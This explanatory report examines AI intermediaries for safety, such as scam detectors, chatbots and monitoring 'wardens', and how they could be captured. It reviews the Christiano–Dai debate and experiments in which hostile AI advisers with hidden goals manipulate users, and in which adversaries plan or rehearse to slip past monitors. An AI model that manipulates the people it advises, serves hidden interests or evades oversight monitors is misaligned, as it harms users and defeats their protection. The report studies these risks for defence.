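# Human reliance on AI intermediaries for safety and the risk of their capture

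## What AI safety intermediaries do and what capture means

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between a person and a source of risk and filters, warns, advises or acts for that person. The spam filter is the most familiar kind. Newer ones listen to phone calls for signs of fraud, judge whether a job offer is genuine, or cut off callers who pretend to be a bank. The *user* is the person the system is meant to protect. Such a system is useful because the user can stop checking everything personally, but this also means that anyone who gains control of the system gains influence over a person who has stopped checking. *Capture* means that an intermediary serves someone else's interest against the user's while still appearing to serve the user.

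Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, a company post of February 2026, describes an ordinary case. Majik B., an IT professional in Sunnyvale, California, took a call on his Pixel phone that seemed to come from his bank. The number looked right, the caller knew his name and address, and the caller's account of a suspicious charge made sense. During the call, the phone displayed a warning from Scam Detection, a feature in which an AI model on the phone looks for speech patterns common in fraud. He hung up, opened his bank's app and found no such charge. Google chose the story to promote the feature, so it doesn't show how often the warnings are right. But it includes every step of relying on an AI intermediary for safety. A stranger makes contact, the system examines the contact, the person acts on the system's verdict, and the person then checks independently, which is the easiest step to skip.

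### Four functions, and what the user can still see

Filtering removes material before it reaches the user, who in the strictest cases sees no sign of it. Google (2025) reported barring over 100 million suspicious numbers from RCS, the successor to SMS, in one month, before they could send their messages. If some of those numbers belonged to honest senders, the intended recipients had no way of noticing. A spam folder is milder because the user can check it, but doing so takes the work the filter was meant to save.

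An intermediary that warns leaves the material in place and adds a verdict, so the user can see both and disagree. The same product can filter and warn. According to Android Central's *Google Messages now has smarter detection to tackle tricky scam messages*, the app either moves a suspected scam to the spam folder or shows it with an alert. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes the alert as a notice of a likely scam above the message, which stays in the conversation. The user can dismiss the notice or report and block the sender.

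How much it helps a user to see the full text depends on the message. In October 2026 Google announced a stronger, opt-in version of Android's scam detection. Help Net Security's *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (2026) reports that it uses Gemini models in the cloud to assess what an unknown sender is after. Engadget's *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* repeats Google's example, in which a stranger sends a photo with a dog, learns that it went to the wrong number, and then asks the recipient's name. The exchange contains no threat or request for money, so a user who sees a warning there has to take the system's judgement largely on faith, even with the full text on the screen.

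Headline figures often combine filtering and warning. Google counts over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, which, according to a footnote, includes both those it blocked and those it alerted the user to. Some of these decisions were ones no user could review, but how many is unknown.

In advising, the user brings material to the system and asks about it. OpenAI's *Event Recap* describes how Jack Stubbs, who leads the company's scam investigations, received a text from a Cambodian number promising easy money for simple tasks. He copied it into ChatGPT and asked whether it was a scam. The chatbot pointed to the urgent language, suspicious links and requests for deposits, and set out steps for staying safe. In News 5 Cleveland's *25 million people are asking ChatGPT this question every week*, Stubbs stresses that users get a personalised risk assessment rather than just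 a yes or no. Users can examine the reasons they are given, so advising shows them more than the other functions do.

But the chatbot also has a blind spot, because it works from whatever the user supplies. Digital Trends' *People are asking AI for help to fight scams now*, a report on a 2026 OpenAI study, says that 57.6% of users describe the case in their own words, without pasting the message or uploading a screenshot. (News 5 Cleveland's looser version also counts people who upload an image in the majority.) Someone already half convinced by a fraudster may well describe the case the way the fraudster framed it.

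A system goes furthest when it acts and the user learns of it afterwards. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) introduced "verified financial calls" in May. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's app and ends the call if the app confirms that the bank is not calling. It also ends any call from a number that the bank has listed as one it never uses to call customers. The user gets a notice. Engadget reports over three million blocked calls in Brazil since June.

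That check is close to a yes-or-no lookup, which leaves little room for bad judgement. An agent that buys or negotiates for its user has much more. The user sees the purchase or deal but not the offers the agent passed over, so a bad choice looks much like a good choice in a poor market.

### How many people use them

Digital Trends reports that an OpenAI study estimates 24.7 million people a week use ChatGPT to check possible scams, making about 131.4 million checks. Interia Geekweek's *1,2 mld osób korzysta z ChatGPT tygodniowo*, a Polish report from September 2026, says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so about 2% of them use it to check scams.

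The growth rate is much harder to establish. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* put scam checks at around 15 million messages a month. The newer figure of 131.4 million checks a week works out to about 570 million a month, or 38 times as many. ChatGPT's audience grew far more slowly, and a change in what OpenAI counts seems likelier than a 38-fold rise in wariness. The press report is also inconsistent. It equates "almost a quarter" of scam inquiries with about 6 million checks a week, but 6 million is almost a quarter of the 24.7 million people, not of the 131.4 million checks. The count of people is probably more reliable. A September 2025 survey that OpenAI cites found that 36% of US adults had used AI to help spot a scam, compared with 16% of older adults.

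Fraud is a small part of the risk that people bring to chatbots. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that one regular user in four did so every week. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October practical advice had become the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), an independent survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them daily. It also found that 42% of adults used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. Many of these requests involve no danger, but a person who asks whether a symptom can wait until Monday, or whether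 a news story is true, is using the chatbot as an intermediary in the sense defined above.

Usage figures like these leave out the filters, which many people have without choosing them. Google switched on Scam Detection for text messages by default, but the phone call version, the one in Majik's story, is off until the user turns it on.

### Why reliance grows

People receive more suspicious messages than they care to examine. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reports a February 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 58% of US adults said they get messages, calls or advertisements every day that they suspect are scams. A Gallup survey in the same article found about 4 in 10, and U.S. News' *Survey* (2026) found 46%. All three surveys measure suspicion, so their figures include some clumsy but honest marketing and leave out every scam that the respondent took for genuine.

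Most cyberattacks and scam attempts fail. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), based on 4,682 US adults, found that 91% had met at least one, while 17% had ever lost money to one and 10% had lost money they never recovered. So for most people on most days, an intermediary mainly saves time and worry. McAfee's *Now Available* claims that Americans spend 114 hours a year, or nearly 19 minutes a day, working out what is real online. McAfee sells scam detection, so the figure deserves some suspicion, but even a third of it would be a substantial amount of time.

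AI makes scams harder to spot by making fakes more convincing. In the U.S. News survey, 79% of respondents said AI tools were making scams harder to identify. Most evidence about what criminals do with AI comes from companies with products to sell. Help Net Security's *The scam economy has found its AI upgrade* cites one vendor's finding that 89% of scammers' AI use went into improving the bait and making scams harder to spot. BGR's *Your Google Pixel Is Getting Smarter At Detecting Scam Calls* cites a March 2026 Interpol report on criminal services that can build a convincing fake from ten seconds of a victim's recorded voice.

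Stubbs sounds less alarmed in Fox News' *Scammers using AI meet their match as OpenAI, tech industry fight back*, saying that the scams are old ones and that the most common misuse of OpenAI's models is basic translation. OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer this view. Yet even by this account, AI removes the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing that people used as a quick way to spot scams. It also makes each attempt easier, while recipients have no more time to check the messages they get.

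It is harder to tell whether an intermediary has protected someone from persuasion than from fraud. A fraud has to end in a payment or a stolen password, and a bank's app can often expose it, as Majik's did. A message written to change someone's political or moral views has no such endpoint, so the recipient has no comparable way to check it afterwards. If AI-written persuasion becomes common and effective, people will have even more reason to want an intermediary to read messages first, but they will be less able to tell whether it protected them.

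### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

This report distinguishes three things that people often call "trust". *Trust* is the user's belief that the intermediary will protect them. *Reliance* is acting on what the intermediary says or does without checking it independently. *Trustworthiness* is how competently and loyally the intermediary actually protects the user. A system can be highly competent without being loyal at all, or the reverse.

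People's reliance on something often doesn't match their trust in it. Majik relied on the warning when he hung up, but stopped relying on it a minute later when he checked the app. Conversely, Pew Research Center describes Americans as deeply skeptical of AI in the same survey that shows chatbot use rising by half. People can rely on something they don't much trust if the alternative is too much work.

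Reliance on silence is easy to overlook. A user who answers a text because no warning appeared is relying on the intermediary just as much as one who heeds a warning, probably without thinking of it as a decision. Here the fine print matters. Google never applies Scam Detection to calls with the user's contacts, so on such a call the absence of a warning carries no information. A user who does not know about the exception will hear it as an all-clear. (Google began rolling out a separate check for callers who impersonate a contact in June 2026.)

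*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with trustworthiness, case by case. Matching trust to average performance is not enough. F-Secure, a security company that published an open test of chatbots on scam scenarios, points out that AI can recognise scams 95% of the time on average and still miss one particular scam 33% of the time. A user who trusted the chatbot at 95% for every scam would be right about the average but badly overconfident whenever that scam turned up.

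### From gatekeeper to possible double agent

The idea of a personal AI gatekeeper predates most of these products. In 2021, people working on AI safety were already debating a future in which automated systems check each message before a person sees it and report its intended effect. The argument was that a defender as capable as the sender could also foresee that effect. A 2022 proposal described a "guardian" that would wrap around existing recommendation systems and rearrange a video or news feed to suit the user's longer-term aims rather than the platform's aim of holding attention. An early objection was that if the guardian learned from its users' flags, groups would organise to flag their opponents' posts as clickbait. This was already a concern about capture, although most of the discussion was about outside threats.

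*Can You Trust AI?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) considers whether an AI assistant serves its user or the company that made it. Its first example is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which said it did not know whether Amazon was a monopoly but readily criticised other technology companies. Its second is a hypothetical chatbot that plans a holiday and might pick a hotel either because it suits the user or because the hotel paid the chatbot's maker. The user does not know how the company trained the system, what information it received or what instructions it follows, and so cannot tell whether it is "secretly a double agent". OpenAI has since introduced advertising on ChatGPT, and six months later it reports tens of thousands of advertisers there. This gives OpenAI an incentive to favour advertisers but does not show that ChatGPT does so.

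Their practical advice is less convincing than their diagnosis. They tell readers to be as skeptical of an AI's recommendation as of a billboard. But they also expect people to depend on these assistants all day for nearly everything, and an assistant is very little help to someone who treats every answer as an advertisement.

### Error, misalignment and capture

Suppose an intermediary lets a fraudulent investment offer through without a warning. This is a *miss*, a real threat that goes unflagged. The opposite is a *false alarm*, in which the intermediary warns about or blocks something harmless. After a miss, the user sees an ordinary message, and the miss could have at least three different causes.

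The system may have misjudged the offer because it was well written or of a new type. Every detector makes honest errors of this kind.

The system may instead be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal nobody intended. For example, the developer might train it to reduce complaints about needless warnings, and it might learn to stop warning users who complain a lot. The fraudster benefits from this, though the developer did not want it and the fraudster did nothing to cause it.

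Alternatively, the intermediary may be captured. In that case, the promoter of the scheme, or someone the promoter has paid, has arranged for this offer to pass. The miss serves an identifiable party and will happen again whenever that party needs it to.

Real cases can be hard to classify as error, misalignment or capture. Help Net Security describes a test in which ChatGPT repeated a fake shop's claim that it was "going out of business", and so passed the shop's sales pressure on to the shopper. A single answer like this is an error, but it becomes capture if merchants discover that assistants reliably repeat such claims and write their pages accordingly. A feed that keeps its user scrolling past midnight is misaligned if the platform never wanted that result, and captured if it did. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports a case that resembles these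 but fits none of the three categories. In 2026, criminals placed their own assistant on the genuine ChatGPT site and exploited people's trust in the real one. This was impersonation, because the real assistant went on working as before.

The remedy depends on the cause. Better models and fresher data reduce honest error. Correcting misalignment requires changing what the developer trains the system to do. Neither remedy helps much against capture, which has to be addressed by changing who can influence the system. A more capable model may even make capture worse, because its explanations of why the offer is sound will be more convincing.

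The pattern of errors over many cases could distinguish the three in practice. Honest errors should cluster on messages that are hard to judge. Errors from misaligned intermediaries tend towards whatever training rewarded, and errors from captured ones tend to favour somebody's interest. A single user sees far too few cases to notice such a pattern, and average accuracy, which testers and vendors like to publish, would not reveal it either. A captured intermediary could match an honest one on every public test and fail only on the few messages its captor cares about, and the user would believe it on those messages because of its good record on the rest.

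## Whether an intermediary can recognise manipulation as capable as itself

Even a perfectly loyal intermediary has to notice manipulation, which is hardest when a message targets the reader's opinions rather than their money. In an online comment thread in 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, debated systems that check each message.

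### Christiano's argument

Christiano argued that if a manipulator can tell that someone is likely to do something after reading a message, and for a reason the reader would not endorse, a defender of similar ability can tell this too. The defender can then block the message, add a warning or adjust for its effect. The clearest case is an attacker who generates many messages and sends the one with the highest predicted effect, because a defender with an equally good predictor will make the same prediction. This condition, in which the defender's AI can predict a message's effect as well as the attacker's AI can, is *detection parity*.

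The defender need not work out whether the sender is malicious. Dai had guessed that the filter would model what an uncompromised Dai might naturally say and flag anything far from it. Dai feared this design could lock in its own mistakes. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effect on the reader, whoever wrote it. If a message leads the reader to a false belief, the AI explains the error. If it contains a threat, the AI helps the user stick to their policy on threats.

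His argument relies on two abilities: predicting that a message will work and recognising that it works for a bad reason. A defender as capable as the attacker is assured only of the first. The attacker doesn't need the second, since a message that works is useful to the attacker whether or not its reasoning is sound. Most of the dispute with Dai is about whether the defender can have the second ability.

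### The derivation

Christiano sketched a simple case in which a user judges something, for instance how much a charity deserves their money on a scale from 0 to 100. X is the judgement the user would reach after ideal reflection, and X' is the one they actually reach. The AI cannot observe X, so it treats X' as evidence and forms its own best estimate, X''. An attacker sends a message M to distort X' and thereby X''.

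Write A for everything the attacker knows and D for everything the defender's AI knows before the message arrives, and assume that D includes all of A. Once the user has read the message, the AI's estimate is the expected value of X given all the AI now knows:

X'' = E(X | D, M, X')

The attacker wants to know where this estimate will land, on average, after a particular message m:

E(X'' | A, M = m) = E(X | A, M = m) = E(X | A)

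The first step is the law of iterated expectation. If someone knows everything I know and more, my best forecast of their estimate is my own estimate. The step fails if the attacker knows something the AI does not. The second step holds because the attacker chose m using only A, so the choice adds no information about X beyond A, and because the result of ideal reflection does not depend on which messages arrive. The final expression does not contain m, so the attacker should expect the AI to end up with the same estimate whatever they send, and no message moves X'' in a direction they can predict.

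Suppose the AI expects X to be 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and the user's judgement normally equals X plus an error that also has a standard deviation of 10. The AI should then move halfway from 50 towards the user's judgement. If a manipulative message raises that judgement by 20, an AI that misses the manipulation ends up at 60 on average, while one that predicts the push subtracts 20 first and stays at 50. If the push varies between readers with a standard deviation of 20, the AI should also give the user's judgement a weight of one sixth instead of one half. Christiano likewise says that a message that shifts X' predictably also makes X' less informative about X.

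The result protects X'', but X' is still 20 points too high. A user who reads the message and acts on their own conclusion is as manipulated as before. To benefit, they must either let the AI screen the message before they read it or accept its estimate over a conviction that feels like their own. The protection is therefore greatest for the people who rely on the AI most, who are also the most exposed to its capture.

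An attacker can also do damage without steering anyone. The message in the last example cut the weight of the user's judgement by two thirds, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to cause confusion.

A sender who controls which evidence is produced can gain a lot by changing a reader's decisions, even if the reader's average estimate stays the same and the reader understands exactly what is going on. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this with a theory they called Bayesian persuasion. In a standard example, a regulator thinks a new drug has a one-in-three chance of being good and will approve it if the chance reaches one half. The company knows no more than the regulator, but it designs the trial. It openly chooses one that passes every good drug and half of the bad ones. The drug then passes two times in three, and each pass raises the regulator's estimate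 to exactly one half, so the regulator approves it. The regulator's estimate still averages one third, and its decisions are right two thirds of the time, the same as if it had rejected every drug. But the trial has raised the approval rate from zero to two thirds.

### The attacker who picks among drafts

A defender as intelligent as the attacker may still not recognise all of the attacker's manipulation, because only the attacker knows which drafts it discarded. Christiano considered an attacker whose AI writes several messages that an ordinary person might send, then sends whichever pushes the reader furthest towards the attacker's chosen conclusion. He thought the defender would see nothing wrong at first, but would notice after a few messages that the errors kept favouring the same conclusion.

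A simple model gives a sense of how quickly this happens. Suppose the defender can measure how hard each message pushes the reader, and honest pushes are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who always sends the strongest of five drafts achieves a mean push of about 1.16. One message like that is unremarkable, since about 12% of honest messages push at least as hard. After three messages, the attacker's expected total is 3.5. Honest totals have a standard deviation of 1.7 by then, so an honest sender would reach 3.5 about one time in 45. After ten messages, the attacker's expected total is 11.6 and the standard deviation of honest totals is 3.2, so an honest sender would reach 11.6 less than once in 8,000 tries.

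After three messages, the AI has grounds to suspect a sender but not much more. If it sets its alarm so that 5% of honest senders would trigger it, it catches about 70% of attackers by the third message. But if one sender in a hundred is an attacker, it flags about seven honest people for every attacker it catches.

Patience also helps the attacker. Sending the better of two drafts gains only 0.56 per message, but it takes 13 messages to look as odd as sending the strongest of five drafts does after three messages. By then the total push is 7.3 instead of 3.5. The push grows in proportion to the number of messages, while the statistical evidence against the sender grows only with its square root. On these numbers, the version of the attack to worry about is Dai's, which allowed for a very long series of conversations.

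*SCI-Defense* (2026) tests a real detector on persuasive text that people add to descriptions so that a language model will rank them higher. When attackers trimmed their text to an honest length, a detector based on length did no better than chance, but the persuasion detector still scored an attack above an honest text in 82% to 96% of random pairings, depending on how much of the added text survived. With false alarms limited to 1%, the trimmed attacks still succeeded 15% to 19% of the time, though the ones that got through had kept only about a third of the added text. The target was a language model, and people may react differently, but as in the drafts example, an attacker who stays below the threshold gives up most of the force of each message, though not all of it.

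The calculation also assumed that the defender knows the honest mean is 0. If the conclusion is true and well supported, honest senders will push towards it too, perhaps by 1.16 per message, and their average will match the attacker's. The spread offers weak evidence of an attack, because the strongest of five drafts varies less than an ordinary message does (a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1). To use it, the defender would need roughly thirty messages and would have to know the honest spread. Christiano conceded the basic point that a defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder, but not whether a strong push comes from manipulation or from good reasoning. The defender can't tell because it never sees the drafts the attacker chose from.

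Selection need not hurt a reader who knows about it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest values picked from a larger sample with the same amount of random data. The selected values are always more useful to the decision maker when the noise in the data is normal, but always less useful for some other distributions. If each draft reflected the truth plus normal noise, a reader who knew the sender had picked the highest of five drafts could subtract 1.16 standard deviations and have steadier evidence than a random draft would give. The defender has a harder task because it doesn't know whether the sender selected at all, or from how many drafts.

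### Dai's objection

In the attack Dai had in mind, someone tells their AI assistant to keep talking to Paul in their name until he adopts some religion, ideology or moral theory and starts spreading it to his friends. The assistant must also keep the chance of being flagged low. The exchange looks like an ordinary conversation about philosophy or how one ought to live. Dai asked Christiano for one concrete sentence that the defending AI might say to its user during the exchange.

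An AI can easily word a warning about a fake bank call, such as "your bank is not calling you". To warn the user about the moral argument, it would have to say something like "this is persuasive but wrong", and it would have to know that the argument was wrong. Dai said that the attack may well contain a false claim, but a philosophical one that neither the user nor the AI can detect.

Nobody knows how to compute X in the derivation. Christiano listed the lack of any definition of ideal reflection among the complications that his simple case left out. An AI might predict precisely that a message will move its user by 20 points and still have no idea whether the message would distort the user's view or educate them. Greater capability doesn't obviously help. It helps both sides predict what people will find convincing, and every conversation provides feedback on that, but no comparable feedback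 shows whether a moral argument is sound.

If the AI played safe by flagging every strong attempt to persuade people on a moral question, it would have flagged the case against slavery too. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) quantifies the benefits that such caution can forfeit. In its model, a proposer picks one option from a set and a responder accepts or rejects it, often without being able to evaluate it. In the paper's worked example, an option is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, where x varies at random around an average of 1. If the responder rejects the option, both get nothing. About 86% of options benefit both.

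If the responder can never evaluate a proposal, the proposer offers the option with the highest x. With three options, that x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, which still leaves the responder a small gain. A fourth option raises the average to 2.08, so the responder loses on average and does best to reject every proposal.

When the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal and the proposer has eight options, the responder rejects most proposals even though most would benefit both sides. Fear of being caught keeps the proposer mostly honest, and 84% of proposals are mutually beneficial. But a responder who cannot evaluate the proposal accepts only about 17% of the time, because accepting more often would tempt the proposer to cheat. The overall acceptance rate is therefore 34%. As the number of options grows without limit, nearly every proposal is good, yet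 acceptance falls to 25%.

The model is about policies and business deals, so applying it to moral argument is a stretch, but the situation Dai describes has the same structure. AI gives every sender, honest or not, more arguments to choose from. A user whose AI cannot evaluate these arguments has reason to reject most of them, including the good ones.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano replied that he had misunderstood the attack. He had pictured people being attacked while going about their ordinary business, whereas Dai was describing people trying to answer hard questions together when some of them are saboteurs and nobody can find the answer alone. For that case, Christiano instead suggested telling the AI not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good, and to rely on carefully chosen material for any new moral progress.

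This rested on a plan to put off moral deliberation until the end of a period of rapid technological change, which Christiano assumed would be short. He saw two ways the plan could go wrong. People might keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them from the manipulation that came with it, or communities might be unable to regain their trust in one another afterwards. He was right to worry more about the first. People deciding how to vote or whether to eat meat are already deliberating about morals, and they will not stop because an AI advises them to wait.

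He also tried to narrow the problem of the hidden drafts. He argued that an AI that can assess an argument on its merits doesn't need to know how many drafts the sender wrote, because it can see what is wrong with the one it received. The hidden drafts should then matter only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the user and the AI do not, or when the user wants to defer to a process that includes other people. This seems right for factual questions, but for philosophical ones it assumes that the AI can judge the merits, which Dai doubts. The exception he allows is also large, since much of what people believe about politics rests on other people's accounts of their experiences, most of which an AI cannot check.

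Christiano's "big caveat" to the original argument was that "the defender occupies the position of the interior". Presumably he meant that attackers can choose whom to approach, when and through which channel, and the defender has to be ready for all of it. He thought defenders had advantages that partly made up for this. For example, people can ignore messages from strangers, and senders might have to put down deposits or accept legal liability. He compared the situation to computer security, saying the problem was not especially hard in principle but might be too hard for civilisation to cope with. He expected the people who were easiest to manipulate to lose their influence over the future for a while.

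In everyday cases, a defender may not need to be as capable as the manipulator, since *LLM Wardens* (2026) reports that even a much weaker monitoring model cut manipulators' success by 21.2 percentage points on average.

### Telling manipulative systems from honest ones

Attackers and defenders with the same resources may not end up equally capable. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, argues that persuasion is easier to train than correct explanation. To train a persuader, a developer pays people to chat with the model and asks whether it changed their minds. She estimates that $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. Training a model to explain things correctly requires experts to check the explanations. Training on ordinary customer feedback already rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear,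 even if nobody intends harm. A commenter on the essay added that the gap is widest in philosophy, where people can still easily report that an argument persuaded them, but hardly anyone can say what makes it correct.

Barnes also gives reasons for doubt. What people say just after a chat is a poor measure of what they will believe next month. Political canvassing seems to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Humans evolved among others trying to manipulate them, so easy tricks should be rare. But she thinks the main limit on persuasion has been personal attention. Friends and partners probably shift people's views far more than advertisements do, and an AI companion or assistant can spend as much time with someone as a friend does.

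Her two preferred countermeasures are finding ways to distinguish systems that manipulate from systems that inform, so that society can ban or label the manipulative ones, and building filters that spot manipulative content at scale. She is less hopeful about stopping people from building persuasive AI, or about teaching critical thinking.

An auditor with access to a model can address the drafts problem better than someone who sees only its messages. The auditor can ask the model the same question a thousand times to see the range of things it might have said, and can check whether it argues as hard for the opposite conclusion when the evidence is reversed. This recovers much of the information the defender was missing. But it works only on systems whose developers let auditors in, which is why Barnes wants AI companies to accept audits, and it doesn't help against an attacker who runs a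 private model.

Barnes also thinks timing matters, because there is probably a "point of no return" after which whoever controls the persuasive systems can co-opt any attempt to certify that an AI is truthful. If people adopt filters that track the truth before then, the filters can protect them. People have certainly adopted AI assistants early, but it is much harder to establish whether those assistants track the truth on contested questions. A user could not tell an honest assistant from one of the dangerous cases Barnes describes, an assistant that gives correct answers wherever the user can check and sounds wise everywhere else. The user then comes to trust that assistant on the questions they cannot check.

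### The argument since 2025

The question came up again under the name "cognitive security", which Jacob Steinhardt's *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026) uses for people's ability to keep control over their beliefs and actions. Steinhardt proposes testing AI systems on realistic simulations of human reactions, backed by large studies of real people. A commenter objected that a good simulation of how AI affects people can also be used to work out how to influence them with AI. This reverses Christiano's argument, since anything that helps a defender predict a message's effect will also help an attacker.

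Someone replied in the same discussion that a large company could already use its own users to optimise for short-term reactions, so simulations would mainly help outside evaluators, who have no users to observe. This is a fair answer for short-term effects. It also implies that there is currently no parity between the companies that run the largest AI services and anyone trying to check on them.

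Another commenter distinguished manipulation of information from manipulation of values, and expected better data and tools to make manipulation of information less of a threat. There may be no simple equivalent of fact-checking for manipulation of values. The commenter suggested having AIs debate one another to expose misleading reasoning, which might work if the judge can recognise a bad moral argument once someone points it out.

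Dai still argues, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which means working out what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Dai thinks this could take several decades at least, judging by the pace of neighbouring fields such as the philosophy of mathematics, and doubts that it will happen in time without a long pause in AI development. Critics reply that many people would judge any such theory by whether it supported what they already believed, and that there may be no good theory to find. Dai claims only "some hope" of finding one that people would accept, and points out that people argue relatively little about what counts as correct reasoning in mathematics.

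AI systems may already have learned what Dai thinks they lack. In *Dialogue*, a written debate involving the researcher known as davidad, one participant proposes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models came to understand what it means to be good, whereas earlier models only mirrored human values. If this is true, a loyal intermediary could judge a moral argument on its merits, and Dai's objection would be much weaker.

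It is hard to find out whether this is true. A model that had only learned which moral arguments people find convincing would make much the same impression on the people it talked to, and by Barnes's reasoning it would be easier to train. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, a 2026 interview with Dai, discusses the related worry that AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Another Forethought interview considers whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since they would be evaluating work beyond their own level. One idea discussed there is to have AIs reason under several sets of epistemic rules and see whether they converge. Agreement would be reassuring if the systems had reached it independently, but less so if they had all learned from the approval of the same readers.

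## How much protection an intermediary gives, and what false alarms cost

In *LLM Wardens*, a preregistered experiment from May 2026, 120 people from the online panel Prolific each made four decisions. Before each decision, they chatted with an AI adviser for 9 to 11 turns. Two of the four advisers were honest and two had a hidden goal. Some participants also had a *warden*, a second AI model that read the conversation and after each turn either sent the user a short private note or stayed silent. The user could ignore the notes, and the warden could not block anything. The warden was a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) than the adviser (Gemini 3 Flash).

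Hostile advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The share of people who made the right decision with an honest adviser also fell by 8.6 percentage points when a warden was watching.

| Decision | What the hostile adviser wanted | Fall in its success | Effect of the warden on honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fund that pays the broker a high fee | 45 points | Users worried more about the worst case and less about expected returns |
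| File access | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points | Users offered single files instead of a folder |
| Board pitch | A bold plan with a probably worse payoff | 38 points | Users chose the better plan more often |
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points | The warden mistook talk of trade-offs for steering |

The hiring result was not statistically significant. Without a warden, hostile advisers did about as well in the hiring decision as in the other three, so the difference comes from the warnings. In the other three decisions, a user can check a warning against something definite, such as an expected return or the name of a folder. Comparing two candidates takes judgement, and an honest adviser who raises doubts about one of them looks much like a hostile one. In one false alarm, the warden objected that an honest adviser was "introducing new doubts" about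 the candidate the user preferred, which is what a good adviser should do if the user is about to pick the wrong person. This is a small example of Dai's objection that a defender may notice an attempt to persuade without knowing whether it is justified.

Users rated the warden 3.9 out of 5 for trust, 4.0 for being understandable and 3.8 for reliability. But they did so before the researchers told them which advisers had been hostile, so they didn't know which of its warnings were wrong.

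Some hostile advisers in the study also received a profile of the user's personality and knowledge. The profile made no significant difference in any scenario, but the estimates ranged from 19 points worse to 20 points better, so the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect.

### A weak warden against a strong adversary

The same team built COAX-Bench, a benchmark in which language models also play the user. It has 14 scenarios, including a sales pitch to a charity and an AI that asks its safety operator for internet access. In the main comparison, the strongest model in each of seven families played the adversary and the weakest played the user. Adversaries succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden. With a warden, they succeeded in 13.5% when it was as weak as the user, 12.8% when it was of middling strength and 10.8% when it was as strong as the adversary.

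The weak warden gave almost 90% of the protection that the strong one did. If a defender needed detection parity to be useful, the gap should have been much wider. The gap was likely small because these wardens mostly had to spot guilt-tripping, false urgency and pressure that grew after the user resisted, which probably takes less skill than using those tactics well. Just telling the simulated user to be sceptical worked almost as well as some of the wardens, which suggests that part of the protection came from suspicion alone.

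The adversaries were told to persuade and could plan in private, but the study doesn't describe anyone training them to get past a warden. A real fraudster who can get hold of a popular warden can rehearse against it until it gives no warning. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) suggests that even modest preparation helps. Its malicious assistants scored lower on a manipulation detector when they could plan a strategy before talking to a simulated user, and the users went along with them more often. The assistants that could not plan tended to contradict the user outright, which gave them away. The warden results are therefore good evidence of how well a warden protects against attackers who ignore it, but weak evidence of how well it protects against those who study it.

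All the wardens were also honest. In the human experiment, their notes changed about a third of the decisions that hostile advisers were trying to influence, but the mechanism doesn't require the notes to serve the user's interest.

The simulated users followed the warden far more closely than people did, so the benchmark is better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much they would help people. It does suggest that explanations matter, since adversaries succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain what was wrong than when it could only warn of a risk. With explanations, honest agents also lost more, 14.8 points instead of 8.6.

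### When warnings do more good than harm

A fall of 35 points against a loss of 8.6 looks like an excellent trade, but only if the user meets hostile advisers about as often as honest ones, as everyone in the experiment did. Let p be the share of advisers who are hostile. If a manipulated decision and a spoiled good decision cost the same, the warden breaks even when

35.0 × p = 8.6 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20%. Below that, the warden does more harm than good. If being manipulated costs ten times as much as losing good advice, the left side becomes 350 × p and the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

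These thresholds are rough. The 8.6-point figure comes from about 240 conversations with honest advisers. If half of those had a warden and around 80% ended well, the standard error is about five points, and a shift of that size would move the 20% threshold to 9% or 28%, depending on its direction. The simulation's figures give a threshold of 40% if the two harms are equal and 6% if manipulation is ten times as harmful.

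Now suppose that one adviser in a hundred is hostile. In 10,000 conversations, the warden saves 35 people from manipulation and spoils about 850 good decisions. It is worth having only if a manipulated decision does at least 24 times as much harm as a spoiled one. That is plausible when the adviser is after someone's savings, but hard to believe when the choice is between two hotels. The harm from a false alarm varies just as much. The users who offered single files instead of a folder lost almost nothing, while an employer who turns down the better candidate may regret it for years.

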